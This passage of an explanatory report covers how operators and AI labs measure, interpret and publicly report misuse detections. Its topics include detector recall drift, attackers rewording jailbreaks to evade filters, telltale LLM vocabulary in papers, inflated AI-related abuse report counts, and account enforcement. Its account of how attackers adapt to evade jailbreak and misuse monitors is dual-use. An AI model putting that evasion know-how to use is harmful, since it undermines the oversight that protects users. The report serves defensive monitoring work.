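Recall can fall this far without any change to the detector. Suppose it catches 40% of attacks with familiar wording and none with unfamiliar wording. If attackers send 500 of each kind, overall recall is 20%. If they then send 400 familiar attacks and 1,600 unfamiliar ones, it is 8%. Detections fall by a fifth, which matches the drop in familiar attacks but doesn't reflect the unfamiliar ones, which more than tripled.

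### How attackers respond to a filter

The wording of attacks drifts even when attackers aren't trying to avoid a detector. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The study assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. If the number of attacks had stayed constant, detections would have fallen by only about 5%, which is easy to overlook, while missed attacks would have risen 27-fold.

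Blocking can speed up this drift, because attackers see which attempts fail. Suppose 1,000 people each want one forbidden answer, and a detector with 20% recall records what it flags without blocking it. It raises about 200 alarms. If the operator starts blocking flagged requests and everyone keeps trying until one gets through, the same people will make about 1,250 attempts and set off about 250 alarms. Once they learn which wording works, the alarms may almost disappear, even though the number of attackers hasn't changed.

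Banning accounts can have a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI scam operations*, large scam centres very often try to start again after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection.

Publicity can also prompt attackers to adapt. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a scam network had removed one supposed sign of AI writing from its text after months of online discussion about that sign. Anyone who used the sign to count AI-written scam messages would have counted fewer, even though the scammers were still using AI.

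A fall in alarms after a block can reflect a real fall in attacks, since some attackers give up. Others may move to a different service, which reduces attacks on this operator but not attacks overall. The operator can look at what the blocked accounts did next. If they stopped sending requests, the attackers may have given up or opened new accounts. If they kept sending similar requests that no longer raise alarms, the detector has lost recall. The operator can also check a signal that doesn't depend on how requests are worded, such as failed tool calls.

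### Telltale words in scientific papers

Researchers have tracked the use of language models in science by counting words that the models use more often than people do. These counts don't measure misuse, because having a model polish or translate an abstract doesn't necessarily break any rule. They are still a useful test of how a detector's count changes once people know about the detector.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million English-language abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its frequencies in 2021 and 2022, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. They never projected that a word would become rarer, which kept the estimates cautious. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected.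 The share of abstracts containing "potential", a far more common word, was 5.2 percentage points above the projection, so at least 5.2% of abstracts had probably been processed with a language model.

Combining words raised this lower bound. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 percentage points above the projection, and a separate set of ten common words gave a gap of 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The true share could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. The bound assumes that the extra words came from models. If people picked up the words and used them in their own writing, the bound could be too high, though the researchers expect that effect to be small and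 slow.

The bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers in those three places may have used models more, or native English speakers may have been better at noticing and deleting unnatural words, in which case the method had lower recall on their abstracts. The same uncertainty applies to comparisons over time.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) studied about 1.3 million preprint abstracts and found that "delve", "intricate" and some other well-known words that models favour began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicised them. "Significant", which models also favour but which attracted less attention, kept becoming more common.

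*How Did Writing Change At CHI* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Of 17 telltale words, 11 were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022, but only six were still that common in 2026. Papers quoting chatbots don't fully explain the 2024 rise, since "delve" was almost as common in papers that didn't mention language models.

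The two studies explain the decline differently. Geng and Trotta think authors began to avoid words that might arouse suspicion, because the decline followed the publicity about those words too quickly for new models to have caused it. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing the words, because only some of the words declined. That argument is weak, since authors would probably delete mainly the words they had heard about. Both explanations could be right, and either way a fall in "delve" doesn't show that authors had stopped using models.

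Evidence from biomedical papers suggests that the use of language models kept growing, although someone who relied only on "delve" at CHI would have concluded that it had ended by 2026. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated that authors had used language models on 31% of abstracts in 2024, and on 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025.

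The method behind these estimates uses the same formula as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Here q is the share of texts that contain a telltale word, f is the share of human-written texts that would contain one, and r is the share of model-edited texts that do. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated f from trends between 2018 and 2022. They didn't know r, but since it can't exceed 1, the share of texts that authors wrote or edited with a model must be at least:

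(q − f) / (1 − f)

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, which gives a lower bound of 25%. The bound depends heavily on the choice of words. For the same month, the 200 rarest words on the researchers' list gave a bound of only 11%, while the best set gave 68%. Nearly every text contained at least one word from the best set, so r had to be close to 1 and the lower bound could serve as an estimate.

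In a simulation with known answers, the method was accurate to within two percentage points. But the simulation added each word to a text independently of the others. If some authors delete all the telltale words, the real figure is higher than the estimate. The estimates also depend on a projection of human writing that becomes less reliable each year.

That projection can go wrong because writing was already changing. In the median year from 1990 to 2018, 1.6% of CHI titles contained at least one verb from a published list of 15 that researchers associate with AI-written titles. The share was 6.0% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 14.7% in 2025. Someone who compared 2025 only with the older period would wrongly attribute the whole increase to language models.

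Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. Kosch and colleagues found no long dashes in CHI papers from 1982 to 1990, because the software that converted scanned pages to text recorded them as other characters. When they counted all forms of the dash together, the rate was fairly stable until 2025.

### The 2025 surge in AI-related abuse reports

Companies in the United States must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. AI-related reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* said the increase reflected "the growing misuse of AI" to create sexual content involving children.

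Most of it had a different cause. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been scanning data it had collected to train AI models. Amazon's software compared files with a database of known images of real victims, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the version of the investigation carried by The Star. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It also said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

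Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, traces the misunderstanding to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI" that companies tick for different reasons. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites a slightly higher total for the first half of 2025, 485,000 reports, of which Amazon sent 380,000. At least 78% of the reports therefore involved no AI-generated material, but newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill had treated the total as evidence of a flood of such material.

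NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* and its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* break down the 2025 figure.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | Over 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| People possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material | Over 182,000 |
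| Other uses of AI in child exploitation | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but in an unknown way | Over 133,000 |

Amazon's reports made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Their number depended on how much data Amazon scanned and how loosely it matched files. We can't tell from them how many abuse images the training data contained, because Amazon hasn't said how many matches were false. According to Pfefferkorn, the reports also left out the files, so NCMEC couldn't check the matches. NCMEC says the reports contained nothing that could help investigators find an offender or a victim.

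Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, which is still about six times the total for 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* gives a similar figure as the year's total. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were "very low-volume". The second claim is hard to accept given NCMEC's figure of 182,000 reports about offenders.

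However, a sixfold rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean a sixfold rise in misuse. OpenAI alone made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, more than all the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2024. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a company spokesperson attributed the increase to greater capacity to review reports, image uploads in more products, and more users. In terms of the five causes, recall may have risen, the company was scanning more kinds of content, and traffic had grown, all of which can increase reports without a higher prevalence of misuse.

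OpenAI can also send several reports about one user or image, and it counts follow-up reports, so the number of reports isn't the number of separate offenders or images.

Companies failed to label most of the AI-generated files that NCMEC found in their reports. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while companies had labelled just over 11,000. The total of AI-related reports also included over a million with no AI-generated material.

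Other evidence suggests that the underlying problem is growing. The IWF, a British hotline, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That is also a count of detections, so it could partly reflect more searching, but it doesn't depend on Amazon's scans.

In 2024, US law began to require companies to report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC says the law contributed to both increases, and that the trafficking figures now more realistically reflect how common the crime is.

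If Amazon adopted a stricter threshold, the AI-related total could next fall by hundreds of thousands without any change in how people misuse AI.

### Keeping counts comparable

Auditing a random sample every month would measure changes in prevalence directly, but the samples would have to be very large if attacks are rare. Making alarm counts easier to compare takes operators less work.

One way is to keep an old detector running, with its threshold and input format unchanged, alongside the version the operator keeps updating. Another is to run the new detector on old logs. For example, Google scanned several archived snapshots of the web and found that injections had risen by 32%. The table extends the earlier example, in which attacks with familiar wording fell while others rose. Both detectors catch 40% of the familiar attacks. The new one also catches 30% of the others, and the old one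 catches none of them.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| Old detector in both months | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| New detector in both months | 350 | 640 | +83% |
| Old detector in month 1, new detector in month 2 | 200 | 640 | +220% |

Switching detectors between the two months exaggerates the increase. Using the new detector for both months gives a figure much closer to the truth. If the old detector's count falls while the new detector's rises, that suggests attackers have changed their wording.

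A frozen detector's recall changes even though its rules stay the same, as happened with the unchanged jailbreak detector and the word "delve", so it tracks old attacks well but new ones poorly. It should examine requests before any filter blocks them. It will probably stay useful longer if it only records what it flags, because attackers then get no feedback from it.

Rescanning old logs with a new detector can undercount past attacks, because developers often train new detectors on recent attacks and they may miss older styles. If the new detector caught only 10% of the less familiar attacks in month 1, it would find 250 and the apparent increase would be 156%. Rescanning also requires full logs, since an operator who saved only flagged requests can't find out what the old detector missed.

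Old data can also show whether a method finds changes where there were none. Kobak and colleagues applied theirs to the years 2013 to 2019 and found that no word exceeded its projected frequency by more than one percentage point in any of them. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell CHI papers published before 2024 from later ones, using only words such as "of" and "into". Given one paper from each period, it would pick out the later one about 86% of the time. When they repeated this with 2014 as the dividing line, the figure was 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An operator could run a new detector on logs from before a type of attack existed, where every alarm must be false.

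An operator can track recall by planting known test attacks in the traffic and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 40 of 200 one month, the 95% range for its recall is about 15% to 26%. If it flags 16 of 200 the next month, the range is about 5% to 13%, so recall on these attacks has almost certainly fallen. Dividing the 160 detections in the earlier example by the new recall of 8% gives the correct total of 2,000 attacks. The operator has to label the tests so they aren't counted as real attacks, and make sure they can't do harm if they get through.

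That correction works only if the planted attacks resemble the real ones. A fixed detector will keep flagging the same 40 of 200 planted attacks however much real attackers change, so a fixed set mainly shows whether the system is still working. The operator also needs new planted attacks based on sources other than the detector, such as victims' reports or security staff who try to break into the service. But if recall falls after the set changes, the new attacks may be harder to detect. Running the old and new sets side by side for a month would show how much of the fall is due to the change of set.

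Piet and colleagues developed another way to find new attacks. Their system takes a suspicious prompt, separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, and checks whether the jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. It missed more known jailbreaks than their best detector did, but it found some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed.

Their best detector retrained itself every week on its own classifications, which cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining like this can keep recall steady while attacks change slowly. It fails when a new kind of attack appears, because the detector labels those attacks as harmless and then trains on the wrong labels. Weekly retraining also changes the detector slightly each time, which is another reason to keep a frozen one for comparison.

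Finally, a count of alarms should be compared with the number of items scanned. Amazon's 1.1 million reports would be easier to interpret if the company had said how many files it scanned. The length of each item also matters. The median CHI paper grew from 7,899 words in 2020 to 10,973 in 2026, so a word used at a constant rate would appear 39% more often per paper. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of language models in 54% of complete methods sections in December 2025, but in only 32% of random 255-word extracts from them.

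A rate can mislead too. If harmless traffic doubles while attacks stay at 1,000, confirmed attacks per million requests halve. Publishing the count, the rate and the number of requests together lets readers see which changed.

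## How operators and AI labs should use and report detections

A tripwire has no effect unless someone responds to its alarms. A company running an AI application responds mostly by protecting its own systems and customers. A lab that serves a model to millions of people also has to decide which accounts to restrict, and it publishes figures that others use to judge the risk.

### From an alarm to a fix

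Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps for handling misuse of its Claude models: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Most companies can skip attribution because they can fix a weakness without knowing who found it.

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that can look up orders, and its detector flags a message from someone trying to get another customer's address. Staff should first read the message and check what the assistant did next, because a detector may flag both a refused attempt and a leaked address, which need different responses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) included sessions in which an AI agent refused a harmful request as soon as it came up, and most of the monitoring models still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. The monitors also tended to raise alarms early, on preparatory steps that did no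 direct harm. Such alarms give staff more time to respond, but they are a poor reason to ban someone.

Context can also show that an alarm is false. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system classified as harmless after examining several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence of how it performs on live traffic than the synthetic test, though Anthropic doesn't say how many such prompts it missed.

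Once staff have confirmed an attack, they should look at what else the account has done. The shop can probably read all the account's messages. A lab needs a faster method, such as the one Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Anthropic used it to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then combines each user's summaries into a report that cites particular prompts. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests misuse, they read the cited prompts. They also read a random sample of prompts as a check, because the model chose the citations.

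This method can reveal misuse that no single request would show. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding advertisers, and only the overall pattern shows which. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't mentioned. Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm.

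Next, the shop should search for related accounts, such as those that share a payment card or have sent nearly identical messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar step. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

That search can fail. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. It didn't tell the police, because reviewers saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, according to DW, the user killed eight people in Canada. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. She added that OpenAI would have referred the first account to the police under its revised criteria. Nobody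 can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but the detector worked. The failures were in the later decision not to refer the account and in the search for other accounts.

A search of one service may also miss much of a campaign. OpenAI notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and that some use several AI models.

The shop can then write a new detection rule and run it on old logs to look for earlier attempts. It should also test the rule on ordinary traffic to see how many false alarms it causes. A rule that flags any lookup of someone else's order will probably stay useful longer than one that matches the attacker's wording.

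The last step, fixing the weakness, is usually the most valuable. The assistant shouldn't be able to open another customer's order, whatever instructions a message contains. David C recommends limits of this kind, which also protect against attacks that the detector misses. Sometimes the weakness is a stolen password or key. Anthropic found that one criminal had used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling the key would have ended that use.

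### How a lab's response reaches other companies

A lab's detectors inform decisions about millions of accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier picks out conversations on those subjects and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block a reply. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and some also get a manual one. OpenAI may then monitor these accounts more closely, block more of their requests, or remove some capabilities. In the most serious cases, it suspends or bans them.

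Labs can allow for a detector's mistakes by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm on an account may justify a mild, reversible measure such as closer monitoring, but not a ban. Even repeated alarms can come from a harmless user, so a person should read the requests before the lab closes the account.

A company that builds on a lab's model can lose access because of its users. OpenAI tells developers that if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, it returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation. Companies can reduce this risk by sending a "safety identifier" with each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. OpenAI can then block one person instead of everyone. But it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken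 block is hard to undo.

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains how an organisation can have alarms about misbehaving agents sent to its own server. According to the page, a pause doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

Unexplained alarms burden legitimate users, who can only guess at the cause. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, sergeykomlev asked the company to say which request had triggered a warning and what was wrong with it. A full explanation would also help attackers, but naming the request and the policy reveals much less than naming the detection rule.

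### When a tripwire is worth its cost

Suppose a detector raises 200 false alarms a month and each costs $50 in staff time, for a total of $10,000 a month. If the detector exposes one campaign every two months, early exposure must save more than $20,000 per campaign to outweigh the cost of the false alarms.

The saving is the harm that early exposure prevents, which may be much less than the total harm. Suppose a campaign costs the company $4,000 a day. If customers' complaints would have revealed it a week after the alarm, the alarm saves at most $28,000. If they would have revealed it after three days, the most it saves is $12,000, and the detector costs more than it saves. A slow response to the alarm reduces the saving further.

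Cheaper checks can change whether a detector is worth using. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a monitor that checks draft replies to customers, where a false alarm costs $0.42, or 30 seconds of an employee's time, and a missed error costs $50. Checking a draft is therefore worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of being wrong. Staff can rarely investigate an attack in 30 seconds, but they can often dismiss an obvious false alarm that quickly. If they could do so for 180 of the 200 false alarms, the monthly cost would fall from $10,000 to about $1,100. The detector would then need to save only about $2,200 per campaign to break even.

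Staff time also limits how sensitive the detector can be. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for reviewing logged conversations, with a threshold that a team can set to match how many false alarms it can handle. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe items, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the next best model. On the service with a million requests a month, that setting would produce about 50,000 false alarms, which would take over 400 hours to read even at 30 seconds each.

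Only about one alarm in 65 would be real, and reviewers might start dismissing every alarm without looking. This is alarm fatigue, which Axelsson worried about in intrusion detection. An operator can reduce it with a stricter threshold or a second model that screens the alarms first.

An operator may not know how many campaigns a detector will expose until it has run for some time. A detector that exposes one campaign every two months on average still has a 22% chance of exposing none in its first three months. A trial that exposes no campaigns is therefore weak evidence that the detector isn't worth keeping.

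### Blocking or watching

Blocking an attempt may prevent harm, but it also reveals to the attacker that the operator noticed something. Watching silently gives the operator time to learn what the attacker wants and to find related accounts, but any attack that succeeds in the meantime will do harm.

If an attack could do serious or irreversible harm, the operator should block it. A shop, for example, shouldn't let an attacker collect more customers' addresses just to study the attacker's methods, because those customers never agreed to the risk. The operator should also block the attack when an agent is about to send money or delete files.

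Watching is defensible when the attempts can't succeed or the operator can contain the damage. Once the shop has limited its assistant to each user's own orders, further attempts to get other people's addresses do little harm and may reveal more about the attacker. Even then, the shop should set a deadline and make someone responsible for checking the alarms, because otherwise it may just be ignoring an attack.

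An operator can also block an action without banning the user, for example by refusing a suspicious tool call with an ordinary error message and continuing to record the session. OpenAI's system can pause a reply while a separate check tests whether the content is harmful, then block the reply or let it continue. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes adding instructions to steer Claude's reply when a classifier flags a possible attempt to create spam or malware.

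These measures reveal less than a ban, but if they are secret, harmless users may get worse answers without knowing why. Those users then have no reason to complain or appeal, so the lab may never discover its mistake. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). A lab can tell users that it has restricted them without revealing its detection rules.

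Banning a group's accounts all at once gives it less chance to adapt than banning them one by one, but leaves some accounts open for longer. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, which was the safer choice because the group was breaking into real organisations.

OpenAI hypothesizes that someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so blocks and bans can obstruct them even if one harmful reply gets through. This reasoning doesn't apply to most prompt injections, where one success may be enough.

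### The privacy cost of logging

Investigating an alarm requires records of what people wrote, which may include medical questions or company secrets. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each interaction and immediately deletes it would miss the pattern. Many customers found the policy hard to accept, especially those in regulated industries such as banking.

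Anthropic's solution is to let customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent traffic and send any alarms to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

This arrangement should work well against someone using a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to catch them. It seems weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. It could also affect public statistics, since Anthropic may not learn which alarms the customer confirmed.

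Other companies can limit the intrusion by deleting logs after a fixed period and letting staff read only flagged conversations. Both measures make detection harder. For example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't run a new detector on last year's traffic. OpenAI also can't explain in detail why it stopped some conversations if the customer has opted out of data retention.

Audit samples are harder to handle, because someone has to check conversations that no detector flagged. Sumers and colleagues say that having people read them raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of a modern AI service. But a random sample of 3,000 from a million requests would expose only 0.3% of them, and reviewers don't need to see users' names. A language model could also read the sample first and pass on only suspicious items, if it doesn't miss the same things as the detector.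 A company looking for indirect prompt injections can often avoid reading private messages by sampling the public web pages its agents visit.

### What a public report should state

A report on detections should give readers enough information to judge how many attacks the detector might have missed. The table shows an example for the service with a million requests a month.

| What to state | Example |
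|---|---|
| What the detector scanned | All requests in June, before any other filter |
| Unit counted | Requests, with repeats counted separately |
| Denominator | 1,000,000 requests |
| How staff confirmed detections | A reviewer read all 300 alarms and confirmed 200 |
| Measured recall, and on what | 20%, or 40 of 200 test attacks written by security staff |
| Changes to the detector | None since version 4, released in May |
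| Results of an audit sample | No attacks in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests |

Even large counts are hard to interpret without a denominator or a record of changes to detection methods and ban criteria. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 in the next six months. This 37% fall could mean that misuse declined, that Anthropic detected less of it, or that Anthropic changed its criteria for bans.

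Appeals don't show how many bans were mistaken either. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, about 4% of the number of appeals. Most banned users never appealed. Some probably knew they had broken the rules, while others may have thought an appeal was pointless.

A report of a detection should name the detector's version, because published test results may describe a different version. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that detects fraud and other harms in text. The researchers couldn't use the accuracy figures on the vendor's model card because the service runs a different system from the model described there.

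Labs and operators that report recall should also describe the test they used. OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including synthetic examples and borderline conversations from real traffic. Such a test can show whether a new version is better than the old one, but it doesn't estimate the share of real attacks that the monitor catches.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) is a good example of candid reporting. Its main checks covered only messages its detectors had flagged, so the researchers say they measured precision well but not recall. They also checked 29 unflagged messages and found four missed cases (13.8%, with a 95% range of 5.5% to 30.6%). They warn that many flagged messages were repeats, which makes their estimates of how common mistreatment is look more certain than they are.

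The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies to report some information in standard templates, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies its completed templates. Standard templates make companies easier to compare, provided the companies count the same things.

The main objection to publishing more is that attackers will use the information. OpenAI leaves some details out of its public system card for this reason. It makes sense to withhold exact rules, thresholds and examples of missed attacks, since people may adapt to them, as the decline in use of the word "delve" suggests.

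The figures in the table are much less useful to an attacker, because someone who learns that a detector misses 80% of attacks still doesn't know which ones. The figure might encourage a few people to try, so a lab could wait some months to publish it or give a range. The lab could also show the details to an independent evaluator to confirm that the public figures are accurate.

### Checking a recent report

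Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, and made claims about those accounts and about attackers in general. The table compares what they reported with the list above.

| What to state | What Guru and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| What the detectors scanned | Activity on Claude's website, coding tool and API, with no figure for how much |
| Unit counted | 832 accounts and 13,873 observed actions |
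| Denominator | None, for either all accounts or all banned accounts |
| How staff confirmed detections | Automated systems and investigators, with no error rate |
| Measured recall | None |
| Changes to the detectors | An acknowledgement that detection may have improved |
| Results of an audit sample | None |

The data support claims about the selected accounts. For example, 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other tools for attacks, while only 6.5% had used it to move from one compromised computer to others on the same network. That 6.5% had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. The difference can help Anthropic decide which activity to investigate first, although the score already takes potential harm into account.

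The data don't support the claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, though it may well be. Guru and colleagues studied only a selection of banned accounts and didn't compare the total number of attackers in each half of the year.

The rise in the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score is evidence that the accounts studied changed, but much weaker evidence that attackers in general did. Anthropic's safety classifiers contribute to the risk score, so changing them could affect both which accounts the company catches and how it scores them. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the riskiest users, which could raise the share again next year even if attackers' behavior stays the same. Separate figures from a frozen detector would make the trend easier to interpret.

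### Rewriting a misleading claim

Suppose a company announces, "We blocked 10,000 attacks, so users are safe." The 10,000 probably includes some harmless requests, and it doesn't tell users how many attacks got through. The claim could also do harm if managers take it as a reason to give an AI assistant access to more data. With a sample of its alarms and an audit, the company could write something like this instead:

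> In October, version 3 of our detector scanned 50 million requests and blocked 10,000. We reviewed a random sample of 500 blocked requests and confirmed 400 as attacks, so we estimate that we blocked about 8,000 attacks. We also checked 3,000 randomly chosen requests that the detector had allowed and found two attacks. This suggests it missed about 33,000 attacks, though the true number could be anywhere from 4,000 to 120,000. We don't know how many of those succeeded.

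A company that hasn't done an audit can still report what its data support: "We blocked 10,000 requests in October, and about 80% of those we checked were attacks. We haven't measured how many attacks we missed."
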